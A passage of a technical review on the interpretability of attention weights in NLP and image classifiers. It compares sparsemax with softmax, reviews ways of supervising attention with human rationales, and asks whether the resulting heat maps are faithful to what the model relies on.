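|---|---|---|---|---|---|
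| SST | 86.16 | 86.27 | 2.6 of 19 | 84.18 | 85.23 |
| IMDb | 91.79 | 91.52 | 12.9 of 280 | 93.06 | 93.24 |
| AG News | 96.28 | 96.37 | 4.1 of 38 | 97.59 | 95.92 |
| Yelp | 75.80 | 75.72 | 23.9 of 130 | 81.00 | 83.55 |
| SNLI | 78.34 | 78.78 | 8.3 of 14 | 78.66 | 82.04 |

Accuracy hardly changed. The largest loss was 0.27 points on IMDb, where sparsemax gave nonzero weight to fewer than 5 percent of the words. Entmax with a parameter of 1.5 was just as accurate but gave nonzero weight to about 28 words on IMDb and 61 on Yelp.

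Sparsemax has slightly higher success rates on four of the five datasets, but Treviso and Martins warn that these rates are comparable only between explanations of the same classifier. The softmax and sparsemax rates come from different classifiers, and a layperson may find one easier to imitate. The sparsemax messages also contained more than twice as many words as the softmax messages on Yelp and SNLI. Treviso and Martins therefore also checked how often the layperson found the true label. With messages of the same maximum length, sparsemax did better than softmax on three datasets and worse on two. The gain was more than a percentage point only on SNLI, from 71.00 to 74.76 percent.

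Sparsity helped human readers even less. Two annotators guessed labels from shuffled words for 200 texts from IMDb and 200 from SNLI. On IMDb, their guesses matched the classifier's 89.25 percent of the time when they saw five words chosen by softmax attention, and 87.75 percent when they saw the words that sparsemax kept, about 13 on average. On SNLI, the figures were 72.00 and 72.25 percent, although sparsemax gave them twice as many words. The top words by gradient produced only 73.50 percent agreement on IMDb. In these tests, both kinds of attention selected useful words, and sparsity mainly removed the need to choose how many to show.

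Treviso and Martins describe success in communication as a measure of plausibility. They still consider sparse attention more faithful "by construction", because the mechanism that selects the words also affects the decision. In their LSTMs, however, the mechanism selects hidden states, which can carry information from other words. Suppose "superb" and "verified purchase" usually occur in the same reviews. The classifier could rely on "verified purchase", carried by the encoder to the position of "superb", and a layperson who receives only "superb" could still match the classifier's labels very well.

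### When the relevant part is known

With ordinary reviews, nobody knows for certain which words a classifier should attend to. Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, avoided this problem by constructing inputs in which only one part determines the label. Each input in their main experiment contained nine small photographs. One showed a car, a plane or a bird, and the task was to identify which. The other eight came from seven unrelated classes. The training data included the label but not the position of the relevant photograph.

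In the model Pandey and colleagues tested, a focus network scores each photograph separately. The model then averages the photographs using the attention weights, and a second network classifies the average. They measured how often the relevant photograph got the highest score, which would happen by chance in about 11 percent of cases.

They first showed that an accurate network can have the wrong focus, using simpler inputs made of points in a plane. In one example with three classes, the network classified every input correctly but focused correctly on only about 67 percent of them. It had learned to give high scores to relevant points of two classes and to treat the third class as background. The classifier still recognised the third class because the average looked different when neither of the other two was present. In another example, the classifier was powerful enough to find the label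 from a nearly even average of all the parts, so training put little pressure on the focus network to improve.

Pandey and colleagues noticed that when a network predicted correctly but had the wrong focus, its weights were usually not sparse, so they tried several ways of making the weights sparser. They tried an entropy penalty, which adds the entropy of the weights to the loss, and spherical softmax, which divides each squared score by the sum of the squared scores. They also tried hard attention, which gives the classifier a single photograph. The table shows accuracy and then correct focus, both in percent, averaged over two or three training runs. In the first column of results, the model takes a weighted average of the photographs themselves. In the second, it takes a weighted average of features that the focus network computes from each photograph, which is closer to ordinary practice.

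| Attention | Averaging photographs | Averaging features |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.04; 79.77 | 95.12; 86.21 |
| Softmax with entropy penalty | 94.76; 79.97 | 95.39; 83.64 |
| Sparsemax | 95.80; 91.43 | 94.23; 85.54 |
| Spherical softmax | 95.17; 91.07 | 95.07; 91.34 |
| Hard attention | 92.13; 87.63 | 74.45; 86.50 |

Sparsemax improved the focus by almost 12 points and accuracy by a little under 1 when the network averaged photographs, but improved neither when it averaged features. One likely reason is that photographs obscure each other when averaged, so training strongly pushes the network to pick just one, while a classifier can separate averaged features more easily.

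Sparsity also can't fully explain the improvements. The entropy penalty made the weights sparser but did not clearly improve focus. Spherical softmax reached 91.34 percent when averaging features, yet on average it gave 4.75 photographs a weight above 0.01, the same number as ordinary softmax. Later work on text also compares entropy penalties with training on human rationales.

On the points in a plane, sparsemax stayed within a percentage point of softmax, with a correct focus in about 77 percent of cases when averaging the points and 87 percent when averaging features. Hard attention supposedly combined 97 percent accuracy with a correct focus in only 12 percent of cases, which is hard to reconcile. A classifier that receives only an irrelevant point can do little better than guess among three classes, which would limit overall accuracy to roughly 40 percent. The results for photographs,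 where hard attention lost 3 points of accuracy in one setting and 21 in the other, are more believable. Training with hard attention also takes about nine times as much computation for the classifier, which has to process every photograph separately.

### Why the results differ

The network that focuses and then classifies doesn't mix information between photographs before attention weighs them, so the weight on a photograph applies to that photograph alone. The only remaining question is whether the network picks the right one. In an LSTM or a transformer, sparsemax may pick the most useful hidden states and still fail to identify the words that matter, because each state depends on many words. The improvement with photographs is therefore compatible with the high entropies that Meister and colleagues found in text classifiers.

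The tasks differ as well. Pandey and colleagues guaranteed that one part in nine was sufficient, so sparse weights suited their task. A long film review may contain dozens of words that support its label, and sparse attention may select only a few representative ones. Those few are enough for the layperson in Treviso and Martins' game, but would not satisfy a developer who wants to know everything the model relied on.

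For text, a natural next step would be to combine sparsemax with tying, so that only a few hidden states reach the classifier and each mainly represents its own word. None of these three studies tried this, or compared softmax with sparsemax over an encoder that processes each word separately. A stricter alternative is to remove words before the encoder reads the text, so that no hidden state can contain information about them.

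## How is attention trained to match human rationales, and how well does it match?

Attention supervision adds a penalty to the training loss when attention weights differ from the words people marked as the reason for a label. In most experiments it brought the weights closer to human rationales with little change in accuracy, though in one BERT model the match got worse. A closer match makes the weights more plausible, but it doesn't show that the model has come to rely on the marked words.

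### From marks to a target

Annotators first mark the words that justify a label. For *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), three annotators labeled each of about 20,000 social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. Two or three people then highlighted the words that justified each hateful or offensive label, on average about 5.5 words in posts of about 23. For e-SNLI, an extension of SNLI, annotators highlighted words in both sentences and also wrote a short explanation. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021) converts either the highlights or the explanations into a mark for each word. A word gets a 1 if an annotator highlighted it or, when the explanations are used, if it also appears in the explanation and isn't a very common word such as "the".

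When several people mark the same text, researchers have to combine their marks. Suppose all three annotators of the negative sentence "a dull and lifeless film" mark "lifeless", and two also mark "dull". A majority vote gives (0, 1, 0, 1, 0). Mathew and colleagues instead average the marks, giving (0, 0.67, 0, 1, 0), and apply a softmax so that the target sums to 1 like the attention weights.

The target is fairly flat, (0.13, 0.25, 0.13, 0.35, 0.13), so they sharpen it with a temperature tuned on held-out data. Dividing the averages by a temperature of 0.2 first would leave less than 0.01 on each unmarked word, but it would also give "lifeless" 0.83 and "dull" only 0.16, a much wider gap than three votes against two. Normal posts have no marked words, and their target gives every word equal weight.

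### The second loss

Training then minimises the sum of two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{att}}$$

The first term rewards correct labels, the second rewards attention close to the target, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts. Matching the target is difficult because attention weights sum to 1, while annotators can mark as many words as they like. Five marked words, for example, can't each have a weight of 1, because their weights can average at most 0.2.

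One way round this is to divide the marks $r_t$ by their sum, which gives a target $\tilde r_t$ that also sums to 1, and to penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from it:

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_t \tilde r_t \log\frac{\tilde r_t}{\alpha_t}$$

This loss is lowest when the marked words share the weight equally, although an annotator who marks two words may not consider them equally important. *X-MuTeST* (2026) uses a similar loss, the cross-entropy $-\sum_t r_t \log \alpha_t$ with the original marks. The same weights minimise it, but a text with five marked words counts five times as much in training as a text with one.

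Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, also use squared error, but with the original marks, averaging $(\alpha_t - r_t)^2$ over the words. This loss can never reach zero when two or more words are marked, but it is still lowest when those words share the weight equally.

Binary cross-entropy treats each word as its own yes-or-no question. It needs a number $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 for each word, with no limit on the sum, and a sigmoid function of the word's score supplies one:

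$$L_{\text{BCE}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \big[r_t \log \beta_t + (1 - r_t)\log(1-\beta_t)\big]$$

*Less Is Moral* (2026), on detecting moral themes in text, trains a separate component with this loss to predict which words a person would mark. The model then mixes the component's predictions with its ordinary attention weights in a learned proportion.

The last form measures overlap. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, chose it because unmarked words far outnumber marked ones and would dominate a loss that counts every word. It is the Jaccard index, the intersection of two sets divided by their union, adapted to numbers between 0 and 1:

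$$J = \frac{\sum_t \beta_t r_t}{\sum_t \beta_t + \sum_t r_t - \sum_t \beta_t r_t}$$

The paper gives $J$ as the loss. But $J$ is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none, so minimising it would drive attention away from the marked words. The intended loss is presumably $1 - J$ or $-J$, since the reported match improved.

The table shows the four losses for "a dull and lifeless film", using the majority marks. At first all five scores are 0, so every attention weight is 0.2 and every sigmoid is 0.5. Training then raises the scores of "dull" and "lifeless" to 2 and lowers the others to −2, so each marked word has an attention weight of 0.49 and each of the others has 0.01.

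| Loss | Applied to | Before | After | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Attention weights | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Squared error | Attention weights | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Binary cross-entropy | Sigmoids | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Overlap, $1 - J$ | Sigmoids | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0 |

Sigmoids avoid the mismatch, but a heat map shows the softmax weights, which can stay the same when the sigmoid values change. For example, adding 4 to all five scores leaves the softmax weights unchanged but lowers $J$ from 0.75 to 0.43. The overlap loss would therefore penalise a model whose heat map is already right.

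Nguyen and colleagues used sigmoids because supervising the softmax weights directly did not work in their models. They don't report which losses they tried. The softmax can't be the only reason it failed, because they trained the same weights towards another target with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and other researchers have supervised softmax weights successfully.

### What human judges preferred

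Overlap with marked words measures only indirectly whether people find an explanation convincing. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) asked people directly. They trained two convolutional networks on 1,800 film reviews in which annotators had marked about a quarter of the sentences. Both networks classify a review from a weighted sum of its sentence vectors. The unsupervised network uses ordinary attention weights over sentences. The supervised network weights each sentence by the predicted probability that an annotator would mark it, so its weights need not sum to 1.

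Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw two copies of a review with its label. One copy highlighted the three sentences with the highest weights in the supervised network, and the other highlighted the top three from the unsupervised network. The workers chose the copy whose highlighted sentences better supported the label, and at least two reliable workers had to agree. Across the 166 reviews that both networks had classified correctly, they preferred the supervised network's sentences for 43 percent and the unsupervised network's for 20 percent, and called the two equal for 36 percent.

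Even unsupervised attention was useful to these judges, who preferred it to three random sentences in 57 percent of comparisons and preferred the random sentences in 16 percent. In the examples Strout and colleagues print, unsupervised attention tended to pick sentences about the plot, while supervised attention picked the reviewer's opinions.

Supervision did not reduce accuracy here. The supervised network scored 90.0 percent, the unsupervised one 88.5, and a network without sentence weights 86.0. Each score is the best of several training runs. The test set had 200 reviews, so the 1.5-point gap between the supervised and unsupervised networks is only three reviews.

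When both networks misclassified a review, the one with supervised attention tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong label, while the one with ordinary attention more often highlighted sentences that supported the right label. Strout and colleagues saw this in too few reviews to be sure of it. If the pattern holds more widely, supervising attention could make mistakes harder for readers to notice.

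### Human marks compared with cheaper targets

Because it is expensive to have people mark words, Nguyen and colleagues compared supervision with two alternatives. They trained bidirectional LSTMs on e-SNLI, HateXplain and Yelp-Hat (about 3,500 restaurant reviews with marked words), and repeated each run three times. Their paper went online in 2025, but its newest references are from 2022, so the experiments probably predate 2025.

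The first alternative replaces the human marks with a rule based on word classes. Nouns, verbs and adjectives make up 73 percent of the marked words in e-SNLI and more than half in the two classification datasets, so the rule gives all other words a target of zero. In e-SNLI, it weights the nouns, verbs and adjectives by their similarity to the words of the other sentence. In the classification datasets, it weights them by how often annotators marked them, so it still needs human marks there. The second alternative, an entropy penalty, needs no target and pushes the model to concentrate its attention on fewer words.

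Human supervision brought attention closer to human rationales on all three datasets, as measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. Guidance from word classes helped on e-SNLI and Yelp-Hat, and on Yelp-Hat it sometimes did better than human supervision. It had little effect on HateXplain, where Nguyen and colleagues observe that the same word can be hateful in one post and harmless in another. The word-class rule limits how much this guidance can help, because in the two classification tasks the models' scores converged on the rule's own scores, 0.65 on Yelp-Hat and 0.52 on HateXplain.

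A weak entropy penalty also improved the match, but with a strong one the F-score on e-SNLI fell from 0.815 to about 0.793. In one example with the strong penalty, attention shrank to a single word in each sentence, "with" in the premise and "rug" in the hypothesis. "Rug" is relevant, but few people would give "with" as a reason why one sentence follows from another.

*A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025; first appeared in 2021) claims that supervision can improve the match "at no accuracy cost", but also reports that supervision lowered performance on e-SNLI. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the drop to the annotation instructions, which told annotators to concentrate on the less obvious words and leave out those repeated in both sentences. If the premise is that two children are lying on a rug and the hypothesis is that two children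 are on a rug, the repeated words are much of the evidence, so a target that leaves them out pulls attention away from words the classifier needs. On e-SNLI, the match also stopped improving once $\lambda$ passed 0.06.

Encoder depth mattered more than the choice of method. With three or five LSTM layers instead of one, attention matched the human marks less well under all three methods, even though classification improved. This fits the earlier evidence that each added layer mixes more information across positions.

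### How much of the gain is real?

Results for hate speech depend heavily on the comparison. The table gives the HateXplain test results reported by Eilertsen and colleagues. The token-level F1 score requires choosing which words to highlight, unlike the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Model | Accuracy | Token F1 | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, ordinary | 0.621 | 0.369 | 0.643 |
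| Recurrent network, supervised | 0.629 | 0.506 | 0.841 |
| BERT, ordinary | 0.690 | 0.497 | 0.778 |
| BERT, supervised by Mathew and colleagues | 0.698 | 0.411 | 0.626 |
| BERT, one head supervised by Eilertsen and colleagues | 0.696 | 0.651 | 0.753 |

Supervision made the recurrent network's attention match human rationales more closely, and accuracy rose slightly. With BERT, Mathew and colleagues' method made the match worse. Eilertsen and colleagues got better results by supervising only one of BERT's 144 attention heads, each of which computes its own set of weights.

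They also varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 100. Token F1 rose from 0.122 to 0.678, while accuracy went from 0.684 to 0.700 with no clear trend in between. A $\lambda$ of just 0.05 gave a token F1 of 0.540. On Portuguese Instagram comments, token F1 rose from zero to 0.771 and accuracy barely changed.

These gains look larger than they are because they are measured against a single head that nobody had chosen for its explanations. The usual BERT attention map already had a token F1 of 0.497, so the more meaningful gain is about 0.15. The usual map's area under the curve was slightly higher than the supervised head's (0.778 against 0.753).

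It's also unclear which loss works best. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several using the same one-head method. On HateXplain, the Kullback–Leibler divergence with a graded target, which keeps the proportion of annotators who marked each word, reached a token F1 of 0.681, while squared error with majority marks reached 0.651. On the Portuguese comments, squared error scored higher, with 0.745 compared to 0.655 for the divergence.

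A third version, cross-entropy with graded targets, reached only 0.474 and 0.322. This is odd because, for the same normalised target, cross-entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence differ only by a constant, so they should train a model the same way. The gap may be due to the scaling of the targets, the different losses used for the labels, or chance, since Muscato and colleagues used one fixed random seed.

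Disagreement between annotators also limits how well attention can match human rationales, because no heat map can match every annotator of a post when their marks differ. Muscato and colleagues measured the average overlap between annotators' marks, as intersection over union, at 0.35 for the English posts and 0.67 for the Portuguese comments.

### Training the classifier without touching attention

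*Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024) also uses human rationales to train a classifier, but explains its predictions with LIME and SHAP instead of attention weights. LIME removes random words from a text and fits a simple model to the changes in the classifier's output. SHAP estimates each word's average contribution across different combinations of words. Only the classifier learns from the rationales, and neither explanation method takes part in its training.

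Their extra loss shows the classifier the marked words alone and compares them with random words from the same text:

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\log\frac{\exp g_y(R)}{\sum_j \exp g_y(R_j)}$$

Here $g_y(R)$ is the logit of the correct class $y$ when the classifier reads only the marked words $R$. The sum covers $R$ and, in the main experiments, two random selections of words. If "dull lifeless" has a negative-class logit of 2 and two random pairs from the sentence have logits of 0, the loss is 0.24. If all three have the same logit, it is 1.10. Training minimises a weighted sum of this loss and the ordinary loss. A search over the weights of the two losses produces models ranging from the most accurate to the most plausible.

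Resck and colleagues tested three classifiers on three datasets and picked one model by hand for each of the nine combinations. LIME explanations of the chosen model always matched human marks better than those of the original model, by 0.4 to 7.0 points of area under the precision-recall curve. The largest gain came with a loss of 9.4 points of accuracy, in a simple classifier based on word frequencies. In the other eight cases, the gain was at most 2.5 points and usually under 1, while accuracy rose slightly in five and fell by less than a point in three.

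These models were chosen using test results, so the balance probably looks a little better than it is. Some explanations also could not improve because they already matched the marks perfectly. For DistilBERT on HateXplain, the average gain was 1.1 points, or 3.3 points after leaving out the posts with those explanations.

They also compared their method with the attention-supervised BERT of Mathew and colleagues, using LIME to explain both models. The two models performed similarly. Their own model scored 73.0 for plausibility and 66.5 percent for accuracy, and the attention-supervised one scored 72.0 and 67.5 percent.

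### Learning to read attention

In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) freezes a BERT classifier, so it loses no accuracy, and trains a second network, ExpNet, to turn the classifier's attention patterns into a score for each word. Mihaila explicitly aims for plausibility and argues that agreement with human rationales is a sounder standard than tests that delete words.

ExpNet uses BERT's attention weights to estimate the probability that a person would mark a word. BERT puts a special token at the start of each text and classifies the text from that token's final state. For each of the 12 heads in the last layer, ExpNet takes the attention weight from the special token to the word and the weight from the word to the token. These 24 numbers pass through a layer of 16 units, and a sigmoid outputs the probability. The network has only 417 parameters. It trains on texts that BERT classified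 correctly, with a form of binary cross-entropy that gives more weight to difficult words.

Mihaila trained ExpNet on two of three tasks at a time and tested it on the third. The tasks were classifying the sentiment of film-review sentences (SST-2), judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and detecting hate speech (HateXplain). SST-2 and CoLA had no word-level rationales, so the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated them for training, while people annotated the test sets.

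| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| Best of 12 established methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| Average last-layer attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Random words | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |

ExpNet had the highest F1 score on all three tasks. It did so on HateXplain even though it had trained only on rationales that Claude wrote for two other tasks. The scores are still modest, and on SST-2 people had marked only 28.5 percent of the words it selected.

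The comparison on CoLA is unreliable. The established methods had to highlight 15 words per sentence, or the whole sentence if it was shorter, while ExpNet could choose how many words to highlight. Several of the established methods found every marked word with a precision of about 0.215, as expected if they highlighted nearly everything. Doing so gives an F1 score of about 0.355, almost exactly what they got. The random baseline's F1 score of 0.387 is also suspicious, because with so few marked words, random choices should not on average beat highlighting the whole sentence.

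The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well a method ranks marked words above unmarked ones, does not depend on the choice of cut-off. By that measure, ExpNet came first on SST-2, but some gradient-based methods did slightly better on the other two tasks. Mihaila advises readers to treat ExpNet's scores as "explanations aligned with annotator reasoning patterns" and not as ground truth.

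## Does matching human rationales change what the model relies on?

Attention supervision can make the weights identify the words a model relies on, but the loss doesn't require this, and it often doesn't happen. The best result for text is from 2019, when supervision made the attention weights of small LSTMs identify the most influential word much more reliably on one dataset, but not on another. In a 2024 experiment on a pretrained transformer, supervision changed almost nothing except the supervised weights. Supervised models often do slightly better on new data, but that is weak evidence that they learned to rely on the words people marked.

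### Identical maps from different models

The attention loss compares the attention weights with a target and has no term for what the hidden states contain. Suppose a review reads "superb film, verified purchase", and annotators marked only "superb". Two classifiers match this target closely, each giving "superb" a weight of 0.97 and the other three words 0.01 each. In the first classifier, each hidden state encodes only its own word, and the per-word logit is 3 at "superb" and 0 elsewhere. The second relies on "verified purchase", and its encoder has spread information about that phrase to all four states, so the logit is 3 at every word. The heat maps are identical, and both classifiers give the positive class a probability of 0.95.

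We can distinguish the two classifiers by deleting words. Without "superb", the first classifier's probability drops to 0.5 and the second's stays at 0.95. Without "verified purchase", the second's drops to 0.5 and the first's stays at 0.95.

Supervision affects the encoder during training, because the attention scores are computed from the hidden states. But with dot-product attention, a score depends only on the part of the state along the query $q$, while the per-word logit depends on the part along the classifier's weights $w$. The encoder can learn to encode along $q$ that a person would mark this word, without changing the part along $w$. A transformer has even more ways to satisfy the loss, because the state used for classification also receives information from unsupervised heads and from its own values at earlier layers.

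Training attention to match human rationales can make the weights faithful in two ways. The weights can move to words the model already relied on, or the model can start to rely on the words people marked. Training can also make the weights less faithful. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) showed this by moving attention away from words that a model still used.

### Finding the most influential word

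*Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019) provides the strongest evidence that supervision helps. The task was to judge the relation between two parties in a sentence. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare", the first party harms the second, and the word marked as the rationale is "hurt". The ordinary model, a bidirectional LSTM, attended to "Medicare", while the supervised model attended to "hurt".

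To find the word that mattered most to a prediction, Zhong and colleagues replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token and picked the one whose replacement lowered the model's confidence most. They then measured how hard it would be to find that word from the attention weights. "Probes needed" is its rank when the words are sorted by weight, and "mass needed" is the total weight on the words ranked above it:

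$$\text{probes} = 1 + \big|\{j : \alpha_j > \alpha_i\}\big| \qquad\qquad \text{mass} = \sum_{j:\,\alpha_j > \alpha_i} \alpha_j$$

Here $i$ is the most influential word. The paper's formula for mass adds 1, which can't be right because the reported values are all below 1. If three words have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the last is the most influential, finding it takes 3 probes, and the mass is 0.8.

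The table shows the results for GoodFor/BadFor, a corpus that records whether one party helps or harms another.

| Measure | No supervision | 100 rationales | All rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes needed, correct predictions | 8.46 | 2.06 | 2.02 |
| Probes needed, wrong predictions | 8.71 | 3.24 | 2.68 |
| Mass needed, correct predictions | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Mass needed, wrong predictions | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

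A random order would need a mass of about 0.5, so the ordinary weights were worse than random. With supervision, the most influential word usually ranked first or second, and 100 rationales were enough for most of the improvement. Accuracy rose from 80.4 to 88.7 percent on the task of classifying a relation as help or harm, given that the two parties were related. The training set had only about 700 such relations, which probably left more room for improvement than most datasets do.

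This is good evidence of faithfulness because the test changes input words and so takes the encoder into account, but it doesn't establish that the model came to rely on different words. The ordinary LSTM may already have depended mainly on "hurt" and carried that information to the state at "Medicare". Supervision would then have moved the attention back to the word the information came from. Consistent with this, finding the marked word before supervision took 8.00 probes, almost as many as finding the most influential word. Counting how often these were the same word, before and after supervision, would have shown whether the model's reliance changed.

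Supervision also raised accuracy from 62.4 to 68.7 percent on the second corpus, MPQA, which covers attitudes in news text. Crowd workers preferred the supervised maps in 34.7 percent of comparisons and the ordinary ones in 18.0 percent, with the rest tied. But finding the most influential word with the supervised weights took 17 probes and a mass of 0.69, again worse than random. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these maps are mostly plausible but not very faithful.

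The researchers suspect that the annotators marked too many words. Rationales in MPQA average more than four words, some of them redundant, compared with fewer than two in GoodFor/BadFor. But redundant marks can't explain why it took 17 probes to find the most influential word. If attention had matched the marks and that word had been among them, finding it would have taken about as many probes as there were marked words. Crowd workers judged 93.3 percent of the supervised maps sensible, so it is more likely that the model often relied most on a word nobody had marked.

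Tests that delete several words at once also give mixed results. On HateXplain, Eilertsen and colleagues report a comprehensiveness of 0.447 for ordinary BERT's attention and 0.417 for their model with one supervised head. Deleting the most attended words thus lowered the predicted probability slightly less after supervision, even though those words matched the human marks much better. Sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013, so the most attended words alone were enough to maintain the model's confidence. For the recurrent network, supervision barely changed comprehensiveness (0.278 before, 0.281 after) and made sufficiency slightly worse. Eilertsen and colleagues describe their explanations as more faithful, but only one of their two measures supports that.

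### Supervising heat maps of images

Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, trained image classifiers to concentrate on the object in each picture, using masks that outline it. What they call attention is a heat map from Grad-CAM, which multiplies the features at each location by the average gradient of the correct class's logit. The added loss compares the map's average value inside the mask, $m_{\text{in}}$, with its average outside:

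$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,(m_{\text{out}} - m_{\text{in}})$$

Because the map includes gradients, this loss restricts how locations contribute to the prediction, whereas a loss on softmax weights restricts only one factor of that contribution. It still doesn't fully control which parts of the picture the model relies on, since the features at one location can hold information from elsewhere.

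Hundal and colleagues trained six networks on breast ultrasound scans, photographs of pets and photographs of flowers. The overlap between heat map and object, measured as intersection over union, was between 2 and 14 percent without supervision and between 34 and 81 percent with supervision from masks. To test faithfulness, they blacked out pixels in order of their value on the map, and in a second test restored them to a black image in the same order. If the map is faithful, the network's confidence should fall quickly in the first test and rise quickly in the second.

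The area under the confidence curve was 13.6 percent lower for removal and 6.4 percent higher for insertion than in unsupervised networks. This is the more relevant comparison here, and the gain is modest. The paper's headline figures are much larger, at 39 and 35.3 percent, but they compare against networks that had learned from poor targets. Those targets were regions picked out by CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and the resulting maps overlapped the object by at most 13 percent. Some of the gain over unsupervised networks may reflect how easily each network loses confidence, because the curves come from different networks.

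Accuracy also rose in most cases, for example from 73.9 to 78.2 percent for a ResNet on the pet pictures, but it fell from 86.6 to 84.0 percent for a vision transformer on the same pictures.

### Checking the rest of the network

If supervision makes a model rely on the marked words, other estimates of word importance should change too. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, checked this by training BigBird-RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, to classify the sentiment of SST sentences. The rationales came from people's ratings of individual phrases, and the results were averaged over 15 runs.

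They supervised one of three maps at a time: attention in the top layer, averaged over its heads; attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how much each input word contributes to the top layer; or the gradient multiplied by the input. They also measured importance with methods not used in training, including DecompX, which tracks how much each word contributes to every state in the network.

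Ordinary training minimises a weighted sum of the task loss and the explanation loss. Ferreira and colleagues also tried a strict version, which minimises the task loss while keeping the explanation loss close to its minimum. The table shows agreement with the rationales on SST, measured as area under the curve (50 is chance), followed by F1 scores on SST and on a set of longer film reviews not used in training.

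| Supervised map | Top-layer attention | Rollout | DecompX | F1, SST | F1, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 |
| Top-layer attention, strict | 87.6 | 28.2 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.6 |
| Rollout, strict | 63.2 | 89.1 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 |
| Gradient × input, strict | 63.9 | 42.9 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 75.8 |

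Supervising top-layer attention more than doubled its agreement with the rationales but barely changed the other two measures. A further method, ALTI, showed a small rise, from 59.0 to 64.5. When measured layer by layer, agreement improved only at the top. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model satisfied the explanation loss locally and still computed its predictions much as before.

DecompX only estimates what the model relied on, so its score could have missed a real change in reliance when it did not change under supervised attention. This is unlikely, because the DecompX score rose from 57.5 to 81.3 in the strict rollout results, which shows that the method can detect such a change.

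Strict rollout supervision seemed to make the model rely more on the marked words, but it lowered F1 by 3 points on SST and by 1 to 3 points on the four other sets of reviews. With the ordinary weighted sum, rollout supervision barely lowered accuracy but hardly improved even the rollout maps (28.7 against 27.9). So in these models, stronger reliance on the marked words came with lower accuracy. The experiments covered one model and one task, and the trade-off may be milder where rationales contain more of the evidence.

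### Gains in accuracy and on new data

Researchers also hoped that human rationales would steer models away from shortcuts and so help them on unfamiliar data. The early gains were small. In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021), Stacey, Belinkov and Rei supervised three attention heads in BERT's last layer and averaged results over 25 runs. Accuracy on SNLI rose from 89.77 to 90.17 percent. It rose by about 0.9 points on MultiNLI, which contains other kinds of text, and by 1.6 points on HANS, whose sentence pairs are designed to defeat common shortcuts. It fell slightly on ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult examples. With DeBERTa, a stronger model, the gain on SNLI was only 0.1 points.

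In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) trained one BERT model to predict which words people would mark and a second to classify the text with the help of those predictions. They did not supervise attention weights. Accuracy rose from 68.1 to 71.2 percent on MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, and from 90.2 to 91.5 percent on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. The 0.4-point gain on e-SNLI was not statistically significant. These results are the best of 72 variants for MultiRC and FEVER and of 36 for e-SNLI, so luck may account for some of the gains.

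The best variants tagged each word as important or unimportant and let the classifier read all of them, which Carton and colleagues admit gives only a "weak guarantee" that it used the important ones. The basic supervised version, which hid the words not selected as important, scored below ordinary BERT on MultiRC and e-SNLI and only half a point above it on FEVER. This resembles the trade-off in the sentiment experiments, although errors in selecting the words also contributed to the weaker results. When BERT read only the sentences people had marked in MultiRC, it scored 73.9 percent, well above its score on the full text.

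#### Four models and six datasets

A broader comparison gives little reason to expect a reliable gain. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) trained four transformers with 110 to 160 million parameters on six datasets, three times each. BERT and ModernBERT read a text in both directions, while Pythia and GPT-Neo read only from left to right. An added loss pulled last-layer attention towards the rationales. The table gives the F1 score with this supervision divided by the score without it, so 1.14 means a relative gain of 14 percent.

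| Dataset | BERT | ModernBERT | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding arguments, familiar topics | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Finding arguments, new topics | 1.14 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| SST | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HateXplain, words any annotator marked | 1.01 | 1.22 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| HateXplain, words all annotators marked | 0.99 | 1.14 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| e-SNLI | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

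On eight further tasks, which Kamp and colleagues made from two datasets of labelled phrases and names, the ratios ranged from 0.95 to 1.05.

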